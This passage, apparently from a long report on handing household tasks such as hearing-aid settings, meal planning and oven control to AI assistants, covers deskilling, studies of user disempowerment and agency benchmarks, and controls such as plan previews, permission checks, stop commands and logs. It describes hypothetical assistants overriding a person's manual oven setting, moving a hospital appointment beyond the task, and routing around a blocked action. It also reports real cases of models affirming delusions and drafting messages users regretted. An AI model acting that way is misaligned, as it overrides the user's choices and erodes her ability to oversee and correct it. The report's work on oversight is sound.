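Suppose restaurant noise reaches the wearer's ear at 85 dB after amplification, and she turns the volume up by 6 dB. The level rises to 91 dB, and the allowed time falls to 8 / 2² = 2 hours. Six decibels is also the most that SoundSense Learn can add in the middle and treble bands. Raising the volume by the full 8 dB of the slider in the Bose trial would cut the allowed time to about an hour and a quarter.

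This calculation is only a guide for hearing aid wearers. The rule applies to sound measured in the air around a worker, and the same noise has a different level inside an ear canal with a hearing aid in it. NIOSH designed the rule to protect most workers over a career of eight-hour shifts, but many people wear their aids from breakfast until bedtime. The legally binding American workplace limit is looser, allowing eight hours at 90 dB and half as long for each additional 5 dB, which gives about seven hours at 91 dB. Most importantly, a person with severe hearing loss may hear nothing useful at a level that is safe all day under the NIOSH rule. The rule is a good reason to be careful about turning up the volume for a whole evening, but it can't determine the right gain.

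Too little amplification is harder to notice. Suppose the wearer can hear high-pitched sounds only at 60 dB or above, and the "s" in a quiet voice reaches her aid at 35 dB. With 30 dB of gain, the "s" comes to 65 dB and she hears it. If she turns the gain down by 6 dB, it comes to 59 dB and she can't hear it, so "cats" may sound like "cat".

An algorithm that learns from complaints could make this worse over time, because a wearer will complain about a crashing plate but not about a consonant she never heard. If five complaints each lowered the gain by 2 dB, she would have lost 10 dB without ever asking for quieter speech. Participants in the Signia trial understood soft speech as well after their changes as before, which is mildly reassuring, but the trial lasted two weeks at most and the average change was small. A sensible precaution would be to repeat a short hearing or speech test whenever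 the total reduction passes some limit.

Some complaints should not lead to a change of settings. In Croucamp and colleagues' study, health workers asked about ear pain, bleeding, infections, and hearing loss that was sudden or in one ear only, and referred people with earwax or other visible problems for treatment. In the United States, over-the-counter aids carry similar warnings that also cover dizziness. If a wearer tells an assistant that her left aid has been faint since yesterday, the cause could be a blocked filter, earwax or sudden hearing loss, which needs urgent medical attention. Turning up the aid would fix none of these, and it might make her feel well enough to put off seeing a doctor.

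### Who may make which change

None of these studies tested how to divide authority over settings, so the division below is an inference from their results and the limits above. It assumes the user is an adult who can manage her own hearing aids.

| Change | Wearer | Clinician | Learning algorithm | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume within a set range | Freely | Helps set the range | If she has turned this on | When she asks |
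| Choice of program | Freely | Sets up the options | If she can see and override it | When she asks |
| Lasting change in gain | After comparing old and new | With her agreement | Proposes it | Passes on her complaint |
| Output ceiling | May lower it | May raise it after testing | No | No |
| Muting | Freely | No | No | Only at her direct request |

Volume and program changes need the fewest restrictions, because the wearer can hear most of their effects at once and reverse them with a tap. She shouldn't have to call a clinic to lower the volume on a noisy bus. A general assistant could help considerably, especially if stiff fingers make the buttons hard for her to press. It needs to identify who is speaking and what they are referring to. If her brother says "turn it down" and means the television, the assistant should leave her hearing aids as they are.

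A lasting change in gain deserves more care than a temporary one, because it also applies in places the wearer wasn't thinking about when she approved it. She should take a minute to compare the old and new settings, both with a quiet voice and in the noise that prompted the complaint. The self-fitting trials give no reason to require a clinician's permission for every such change when the hearing loss is mild or moderate. It would help if the clinician could see the changes afterwards, which Widex already allows with the wearer's consent. A clinician who sees that a patient has made the same correction in five places can build it into the patient's main settings.

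A general assistant can contribute less to lasting changes. It can turn "everyone sounded tinny at Mum's" into a clear complaint and pass it to the maker's fitting software, which has the audiogram and the sound levels. Letting the assistant set the gains itself would mean relying on an ability that nobody has yet tested on a person. If good trials appear, this limit on setting gains should be easier to relax than the other restrictions.

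Raising a hearing aid's output ceiling too far could damage the wearer's remaining hearing, and the wearer may not notice the damage until it is permanent. For an over-the-counter aid, the manufacturer should fix the ceiling within the legal maximum. For a prescription aid, a clinician may have good reason to set it higher after measuring what the ear can tolerate. Wearers can lower the ceiling more safely, though a very low one may distort loud speech.

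A muted hearing aid could leave its user hearing less than with no aid at all, because it may block some of the sound that would otherwise enter the ear. An assistant that muted a user's aids because she seemed to be concentrating might make her miss a smoke alarm or someone calling her name. Muting does no damage and a tap reverses it, but she might not hear the assistant offer to turn the aids back on.

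## What long reliance does to a user, and how models are told to respond

Dividing control over a hearing aid's settings works only if the wearer notices when something sounds wrong and knows how to fix it. After a year of leaving the settings to an assistant, she may be worse at both, because unused skills fade and people watch less closely for mistakes when a machine rarely makes them. Her routines can also become more rigid, because the assistant learns from her past choices, some of which it made for her.

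These effects need different tests. Researchers would take the assistant away and watch a cook work to find out whether she has lost skill, but they would leave it in place and have it make a mistake to find out whether she has stopped checking it. Neither test would reveal a hardened routine, which can develop even if she cooks well and reads every menu.

### How a dinner planner narrows its own menu

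Suppose a family likes 14 dinners equally, and in the first week a planner picks seven of them, one for each night. Each week after that, the planner repeats the dishes the family ate and drops for good any they refused, filling the gaps with dishes they have accepted. The family refuses one dinner in ten for reasons that have nothing to do with the dish, such as a big lunch.

A dish that comes up once a week then has a 90% chance of surviving each week. After n weeks, the average number of the original seven still on the menu is

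7 × 0.9^n

| Weeks | Dishes left | Dinners accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 8 | 3.0 | 90% |
| 12 | 2.0 | 90% |

The true numbers would be lower because the remaining dishes also fill the empty nights, which gives the user more chances to refuse them. The seven dishes left out in the first week are never offered.

After three months, the planner's records show a family that eats two dishes and appears happy with dinner nine nights out of ten. No one could tell from these records whether the family loves chicken or just keeps getting it. A manufacturer that monitored only the acceptance rate would see no problem, since the rate never changes. If the family got bored and refused more dinners, the planner would drop dishes even faster.

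The planner is invented, and a real one would hopefully be less crude. Many families also repeat the same meals without any software, so a fair test would compare the menus of households with and without a planner over several months. But the menu would narrow with other numbers too, as long as a dish can leave it more easily than it can come back.

The planner could fix this fairly easily by reserving one night a week for a dish it has dropped or never tried. On average, the menu would lose 0.6 dishes a week over the other six nights and gain 0.9 on the seventh, so it would stay varied. The planner should also record which dishes it offered, so that it doesn't treat a dish as unwanted when it was never offered.

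Nobody in the family made the choice that the planner learned from, whereas the Nest owner whose thermostat learned the wrong temperature from his daughter's visit had at least turned the dial himself. A hearing aid would have the same flaw as the planner if it counted every program change the wearer didn't reverse as a success.

### Why automation makes taking over harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of fading skill and attention. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plant operators. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. She argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

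Taking over from an automated system requires skills that deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Someone who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. They can't easily tell whether a fault in the plant or their own corrections are causing the swings. They also take over when something has probably already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

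Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge described a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have had that practice.

She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for no more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

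Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a fridge has a worn door seal, its thermostat runs the compressor longer and the food stays at 4 °C, until a hot day when the compressor can't keep up. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift to maintain their skills, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. One of her ironies is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at dealing with trouble.

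In her paper, Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, most of them about professionals at control panels. The argument explains why skill and attention might decline at home, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

One of the few direct measurements of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how colonoscopies done without AI changed after four Polish centres began using such a tool routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study that directly measured how clinicians perform without AI after using it.

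Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed the 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies in the comparison. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the AI tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In an analysis that included age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma (odds ratio 0.69), HMP Global Learning Network reported.

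Marcin Romańczyk said the result surprised him and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause, according to Fortune (2025). But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, and they compared two different groups of patients at different times of year. Once a centre has an AI tool, the patients it still examines without it may also differ from its usual patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

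Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may have kept their skill and searched less carefully because they were used to having help. That would matter just as much to the patient, but a reminder might fix it, whereas lost skill would take practice to regain.

Some research on the same kind of tool suggests the opposite. Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls their findings "a reassuring signal". A tool that keeps pointing at adenomas could plausibly teach doctors what to look for. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, describes the evidence on both effects as scarce. The Polish result is therefore best treated as an early warning.

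### From the clinic to the kitchen

Endoscopists have years of training and perform the same search repeatedly, and clinics record how often they find something. Few family cooks have had any training, and nobody keeps records that would show a decline in their skill. Someone who never learned to cook has little skill to lose and may gain some from an assistant that talks her through a risotto.

Skills may also fade faster at home. The endoscopists still carried out the whole examination, with hints on a screen, whereas a dinner planner can take over the choice of meal completely. A cook who follows its instructions practises chopping and stirring but not deciding what to make from half a cabbage and some eggs. A figure from a clinic, such as 6 percentage points, therefore cannot be applied to home cooking.

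Lost attention probably carries over to home users better than lost skill, because it doesn't depend on professional training. Suppose a planner makes one dangerous mistake with an allergen in every 500 dinners. A family that reads the menu each evening would, on average, read more than a year of correct menus for each wrong one. Bainbridge observed that people won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. That applies to the family's menu, though her half-hour limit doesn't, because a menu takes ten seconds to read.

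Checking everything the assistant does is also a poor solution. Bainbridge described a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. Similarly, a cook who replans every dinner to check the meal planner would save time by planning without it.

Forgetting a skill usually does less harm at home than in a clinic. A missed adenoma can become cancer, whereas a cook who has forgotten how to make a curry can make something simpler. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and causes little loss, which is true of most home appliances but not of aircraft in flight or hearing aids. A wearer whose aids shut down during a conversation can no longer follow it.

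### Which skills a person can afford to lose

People give up skills all the time, often gladly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill takes power away from a person only if she needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, which they don't consider a loss of power over one's life.

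That standard allows a household to forget a great deal. Few people will miss knowing what 30 wash cycles do, and someone who has always hated planning meals may use the time saved for something she cares about. Losing the same skill would be serious for a person who loves cooking, because cooking is part of what she values. If both ask for a menu, an assistant can't tell them apart from that request alone.

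The GPS example is less clear-cut than it looks, because a driver who can't read a map has a problem if her phone dies in the hills. A skill she doesn't need on most days can become essential when the assistant fails, so it makes sense to ask what she would need then.

| If this fails | She can afford to forget | She still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner planner | How to plan a varied week | Who must not eat what, and how to tell when chicken is cooked |
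| Oven control | The usual temperature for each dish | How to turn the oven off at the appliance |
| Heating schedule | How to program it | How to set the temperature by hand |
| Hearing aid app | What each program does to the sound | How to change the volume on the aid, and that sudden hearing loss is urgent |

She could learn the right-hand column in an afternoon, but she would have to use it now and then to remember it. The household version of Bainbridge's manual period might be cooking one dinner a week without the assistant. That is far easier to arrange than manual control of a chemical plant, and people who enjoy cooking will do it anyway. Someone who can't operate the oven by hand needs another person, or a second means of control, for when the assistant stops working.

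### What people hand over in conversation

A person might lose more than skill. Sharma and colleagues studied how often conversations with an AI assistant could leave people with false beliefs, judgements that are not really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that any of these applies to her. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to conversations with its Claude models.

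A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, an assistant that confirms a delusion has severe potential to distort beliefs. For actions, a severe rating means that the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software designed to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That test is lenient because the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "mild" would pass against three of the four possible human ratings.

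| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
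| The same, in talk about health and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, in software development | Under 1% |

Severe potential to distort users' value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort their beliefs, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

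In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. But they were above average when a user had adopted false beliefs, presumably because the user didn't know anything was wrong.

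This is a problem for companies that train models on what users prefer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which predicts how good an answer is and supplies a training signal for an assistant. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. This didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common, so the model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor corrected for it.

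The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. Newer models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people may have started giving ratings.

The study provides less evidence about meal planning. Its scale rates help with low-stakes and technical tasks as "none", so a request for a menu would normally get that rating. The researchers also rated each conversation separately, so they could not have seen dependence that builds up over hundreds of short requests. They did find some extreme cases, including people who asked "should I shower or eat first". Many of the heaviest users were in distress and had little other support, so their conversations are a poor guide to how a meal planner affects a busy person.

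Sharma and colleagues do not treat all deference as harmful. They point out that adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them, and they see more danger when this happens without informed consent or safeguards. A user who understands what she is delegating and can take it back is in a different position from one who gradually came to rely on an assistant without deciding to.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

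Both companies publish long documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values the company wants Claude to have and is used in Claude's training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2025. The table compares them on the points that matter most for a standing instruction.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
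| The user's authority | Treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them | Obey users and developers, except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer |
| Reliance | Care about people's deeper interests instead of just pleasing them | Aim for the user's benefit, not revenue or time spent without benefit |
| Scope | Don't undermine people's ability to oversee the model and stop an action | Stay within bounds |
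| Side effects | Avoid inappropriately dangerous or harmful actions | Control side effects, especially when filling in details the user left out |

The companies differ most in their starting point. OpenAI starts with the Chain of Command, a framework that settles which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI explains that the framework also covers vague instructions to agents, which should fill in the details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects. Under the framework, a user's instruction stands unless there is a specific reason to set it aside.

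Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules. It rejects "naive instruction-following" as a definition of helpfulness and wants Claude to consider what a person actually wants. It favours firm rules where mistakes would be so serious that the model has to be predictable. By that reasoning, an assistant should use judgement when choosing dinner but follow a rule when setting a hearing aid's maximum output.

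These documents describe how models are meant to behave, but models don't always behave that way. Anthropic acknowledges this and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. A family may not know which company's model is in its oven, let alone which document applies to that model.

### "Don't ask me again"

Suppose the woman from the bus, after a bad week, tells her assistant, "Decide my meals, my schedule and my hearing settings from now on, and don't ask me again." Neither company's principles fully settle how to respond to this request, so what follows is an interpretation of them.

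Meals are the easiest part to accept. She is an adult who would rather not plan dinner, and the instruction seems harmless. But she almost certainly meant questions such as "chicken or curry?", not whether her brother's girlfriend can eat fish. A model that follows Anthropic's approach should still ask about the guest because it would consider what the user really intended, and one that follows OpenAI's should ask because it could treat an allergic reaction as a side effect to control.

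Taken literally, the ban on questions would also make the assistant do less. Under Horvitz's rule, an assistant that can't ask must either act or do nothing. With the values used earlier, it should heat the oven only if it is more than 99% sure that she wants it on. On many evenings it would be less sure than that, and she would come home to a cold oven.

She can let the assistant fill her free evenings, but her schedule involves other people, and she can't let it decide for her brother when he comes to dinner. The assistant also shouldn't change her hospital appointments unless she has told it that it can. Cancelling one to make room for a haircut would follow the wording of her instruction but defeat its purpose, and both companies' principles should rule it out.

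The hearing settings need the tightest limits. She can authorize a general assistant to change the program and the volume, but that doesn't give it the measurements it would need to go further. The assistant also can't take her silence as approval, since she may not notice sounds that a bad setting has removed.

The user told the assistant to stop asking questions "from now on". She can change her mind, but without the questions she has few other occasions to think about it. If the assistant never raises the subject, her skill and attention may decline while the instruction stays in force. Because she has forbidden only questions, a brief weekly report of what the assistant changed would respect her wording and fit OpenAI's aim of giving users the information they need for their own decisions.

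A good reply would probably accept most of the request, settle questions about allergies, spending and fixed appointments in one short conversation, and state what the assistant will not change without consulting her. A model that leans towards obedience may treat a request made on one exhausted evening as a permanent arrangement, while one that leans towards judgement may second-guess a competent woman who has thought about it and simply hates planning.

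### Testing whether models leave people in control

Published principles don't show what a model will do. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting on purpose. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and scored their quality, and the researchers selected 500 varied ones. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the models' answers, starting each at ten points and deducting some for each fault.

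| Behaviour | A good answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for the crucial detail the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an odd but harmless value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out the one false statement in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user, who has asked the model to make it | 39.2% |
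| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, for example, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No developer did best at everything. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's, but they scored lowest for respecting unusual values, at 25.1%. Such an assistant might leave a career decision to its user but try to talk her out of eating only green food on Fridays.

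Newer models sometimes did worse. Three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while the two Claude 4 models scored 12.7% and 23.9%.

The researchers had 468 people grade 900 of the answers. The automatic grader, o3, agreed with the average human grade at 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. The grader therefore represents typical opinion fairly well, but people disagree a lot about what counts as supporting someone's agency.

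Sturgeon and colleagues later tested nine models from 2026 on 600 of the messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9% overall and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.3%. The other seven ranged from 30.9% for GPT-5.4-mini to 44.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.6-Terra got 39.6%. Companies have released stronger models since.

That second test also varied the standing instructions. In one version, the models were told to support the user's autonomy, and in another, to follow requests directly and avoid follow-up questions, much as the woman told her assistant. All nine models scored lowest under the instruction to be direct. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 56.7% with the first instruction to 35.5% with the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 78.6% to 72.1%.

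Deferring important decisions changed the most, by 30 percentage points on average and by 51 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Part of the difference arose because the models were following the autonomy instruction, which named some of the behaviours that the test rewards. Whatever the cause, one sentence that an appliance maker writes, and that the owner may never see, can change how much an assistant in the household leaves to her.

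The benchmark is only loosely relevant to household delegation. Each test is a single message, so it can't detect a habit that forms over months. The students in the learning tests ask for guidance without the answer, unlike a cook who just wants the recipe. The decisions tested are large, such as whether to quit a job. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn developers not to treat the scores as a target, because some users would reasonably rather get a direct answer than be asked another question.

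A test of written answers also can't show whether an agent that can act will stay within its task. An assistant with permission to plan dinner might move a hospital appointment to make time for the shopping. A user who had told it not to ask again might find out only when she missed the appointment.

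## Controls that keep the user in charge

The user could have prevented the change to her hospital appointment, or caught it sooner, in several ways. She could have told the assistant never to touch medical appointments, or read its plan for the day before it started. The assistant could have asked her to confirm the change. Afterwards, she might have spotted the new date in her calendar or found the change in a log, and then reversed it. These controls take some effort, and each one misses mistakes that another would catch.

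### Limits set in advance

A limit works even when the user isn't paying attention. Suppose a user caps her weekly grocery order at £80 and forbids the assistant to heat the oven while the flat is empty. The software that checks the assistant's permissions then blocks any command that breaks these limits, even if the assistant has misunderstood her. A hearing aid's output ceiling similarly limits how loud the assistant can make it.

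Limits fail in situations nobody foresaw. A ban on heating the oven in an empty flat won't stop the assistant from heating it with a plastic tray inside while the user is in the shower. A limit that is too tight may not last either. If an £80 spending cap blocks an order in the week the user's brother is staying, she may delete the cap instead of raising it for that week.

One solution is to restrict the assistant but not the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this approach in the company's programming assistant, which runs commands on a user's computer. An automated check reviews the commands, and the company designed it never to approve sending private data to outsiders. A user who wants to send such data has to leave the automatic mode or run the command herself. Similarly, an oven could prevent an assistant from setting it above 230 °C but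 let the user do so with the knob.

### Reading the plan first

A preview lists the steps an assistant intends to take, so the user can correct a misunderstanding before it has any effect. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested previews with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. Depending on their group, participants could edit the assistant's plan, correct its actions one at a time as it carried the plan out, do both, or do neither. The table shows the percentage of people in each group whose task ended correctly.

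| Task | Neither | Correct actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay off a credit card | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a television repair | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Set and change alarms | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book return flights | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The averages do not differ significantly, but the individual tasks show how editing can help or harm a plan. In the currency task, the plan put two exchanges into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always dropped an exchange unless someone split the step, which few people did. In the alarm task, the plan was correct from the start, and people who could edit it sometimes broke it.

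The plan for the Japan trip was also correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People could catch this mistake only while the assistant was carrying out the plan. Across the study, 235 of the 717 tasks with a perfect plan still ended wrongly. Nearly half of those 235 failed because the assistant filled in a wrong detail.

Participants also trusted tidy-looking plans too readily. Of those who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% said they trusted each of the three flawed plans to produce the right result. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

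Current models would write better plans, so users would find fewer flaws and have more chances to spoil a good plan. They may still trust a bad plan just as readily. The study's plan format also had rules about steps and sub-steps that households shouldn't have to learn. He et al. suggest showing the resulting action next to each step. For dinner, that could be "Oven: 200 °C, 6:30 to 7:40", which a cook can check much faster than a paragraph about preparing the chicken.

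### Do more questions protect people?

A confirmation request pauses a single action until the user answers. If she reads the request, she can catch a mistake that the limits allow and the plan doesn't show. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve without looking.

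Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, and they might guard their own computers better. Anthropic also published the results to justify asking users less often. But the fall from 17% to 5% over a session seems to come from people no longer reading, since the environment was equally artificial at the start and the end and can't easily explain the change.

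This suggests that an assistant could protect its user better by asking less. Suppose it asks about everything, and she catches 5% of the dangerous actions. If asking rarely would keep her at 17%, it comes out ahead as long as its few questions cover more than

5/17 = 29%

of the dangerous actions. An assistant that asked only about heat, payments, allergens and medical appointments would probably cover far more than that. By Horvitz's threshold rule, those are also the cases in which a question is most likely to be worth the interruption.

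Even at a 17% refusal rate, she would still approve five out of six dangerous actions, so confirmation is a weak main defence for an oven, however well the assistant times it. Software may do better at some of the checking. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total only to 943. This supports more delegation, at least where the command itself reveals the danger. An automated check can detect the danger in a command to delete a database, but it can't detect from "heat the oven to 200" that there is a plastic tray inside.

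People may also think harder about one large decision than about many small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety concerns, and participants in the study by He and colleagues missed flaws in plans they had the chance to read. Still, an assistant could reasonably show one plan for the evening, with the allergens at the top, and then ask one question before turning on the oven.

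### Seeing what it is doing, and stopping it

Once the assistant has started, the user needs to see what each device is doing, who set it and what will happen next. A display helps her notice things she approved and then forgot, such as an oven that has been on for two hours. It has to be where people are, since her brother can't see her phone from the kitchen. An app that has lost contact with the oven may keep showing "off" when the oven is on, so it should also show when it last received data from the appliance.

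Noticing a problem helps a user only if she can interrupt the assistant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes as people get used to Claude Code. New users let it run without approving anything in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

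Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Claude itself stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always have stopped at the right moments.

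At home, a cook relies on an alert to bring her back so she can interrupt the assistant, because a chicken roasts for over an hour while she is in another room. A programmer using Claude Code usually sits in front of the work, and half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds.

The word "stop" can also mean either ending one action or ending the whole task. When Anthropic's check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to reach the same goal. That is helpful when a shop has run out of chicken, but a woman who stops the oven doesn't want the assistant to start the air fryer instead. Her command should end the whole task and leave everything in a safe condition. The oven's heat should be off, the grocery basket unpaid, and the hearing aid back on the last program she chose.

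### Stopping without hearing

Suppose the woman on a noisy train asks the assistant to mute her hearing aids. It mutes them, then asks through the aids, "Muted. Shall I turn them back on at your stop?" She doesn't hear the question, so she can't answer it and may miss her stop.

The assistant should have spoken before muting the aids. It also needs a way to communicate with her that doesn't depend on her hearing, such as a vibration from her phone or watch and a large button on the screen. At home, a light would also work. If the phone's battery runs out, its vibration and button stop working, so a control on the aid itself should be able to restore the sound. The mute could also end automatically after half an hour, in case she forgets it.

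Other people need different combinations. A blind cook may not see a warning light, and someone with stiff hands may not be able to press a small button quickly. Speech recognition may miss "stop" over the noise of an extractor fan, or misinterpret it, as Gemini for Home did with timers and alarms. The two channels should fail for different reasons, so a voice command and a large touch pad beside the cooker make a better pair than two voice assistants in the same noisy room.

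Someone other than the owner may need to stop a device. For example, if an oven is smoking, the owner's brother should be able to turn it off even if he has no access to her app.

### Undo

An undo command restores the settings from before a change. Some participants in He and colleagues' study asked for one while editing plans. It helps with mistakes that people notice only when they see the result.

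How useful an undo control is depends on the task. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests letting users rerun a step they are unhappy with, which works for a research report but not for a roast.

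A delay can give the user time to cancel some actions that can't be undone later. If the assistant holds a grocery order for thirty minutes before sending it, the user can still remove an unwanted item, but only if they check the basket in time.

Undoing a change should also remove it from the assistant's memory, so that the assistant doesn't learn from it. Undoing an old change can overwrite a newer one. For example, the assistant might raise the heating at six, and the user's brother might lower it at eight. If the user presses undo at nine, restoring the setting from before six would also cancel her brother's change, so the app should show her both changes and let her choose which one to undo.

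### Who changed what, and who is responsible

A log can reveal problems that nobody saw at the time. The log for the evening when the brother turned the oven down and the assistant turned it back up might contain the following entries.

| Time | Change | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30 | Off to 200 °C | Assistant | Her request to make dinner |
| 7:12 | 200 to 160 °C | Oven knob | None recorded |
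| 7:13 | 160 to 200 °C | Assistant | Temperature differed from its plan |

The log lets her see that the assistant reversed a change made by hand, so she can tell it not to do that again. Without the log, she might blame her brother for the burnt pie. A log might also have shown who or what started the June ovens.

The permission layer should write the log entries, because a language model may describe its own actions wrongly. Even an accurate log is little help if nobody reads it, or if the household shares one account and every entry carries the same name. The log also records when people came home and what they did there, which a controlling partner could misuse. Recording only changes to devices and deleting entries after a few months would reduce that risk, but might lose evidence that somebody needs later.

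Such evidence may soon be more valuable in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on compensation for people harmed by defective products. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and member states must have national laws in place by then.

The new EU directive on defective products counts software as a product, according to a European Parliament summary. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds that this includes software built into other goods. The directive also treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, DataGuidance (2024) reports. Someone injured by an oven that an assistant wrongly turned on may therefore have a claim against the assistant's developer as well as the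 oven's maker, if the software was defective.

Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists duties to disclose evidence, presumptions that a product was defective, and liability that extends to updates. The disclosure duties matter because the company often holds the log that someone injured in a kitchen fire would need as evidence. Liability for updates matters because an assistant that was safe when the user bought it could suddenly become unsafe after an update.

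A logged approval from the user may not clear the company. When 86% of paid testers approve a clearly dangerous command, a recorded approval is poor evidence that the person understood the risk. It is uncertain how courts will treat such approvals.

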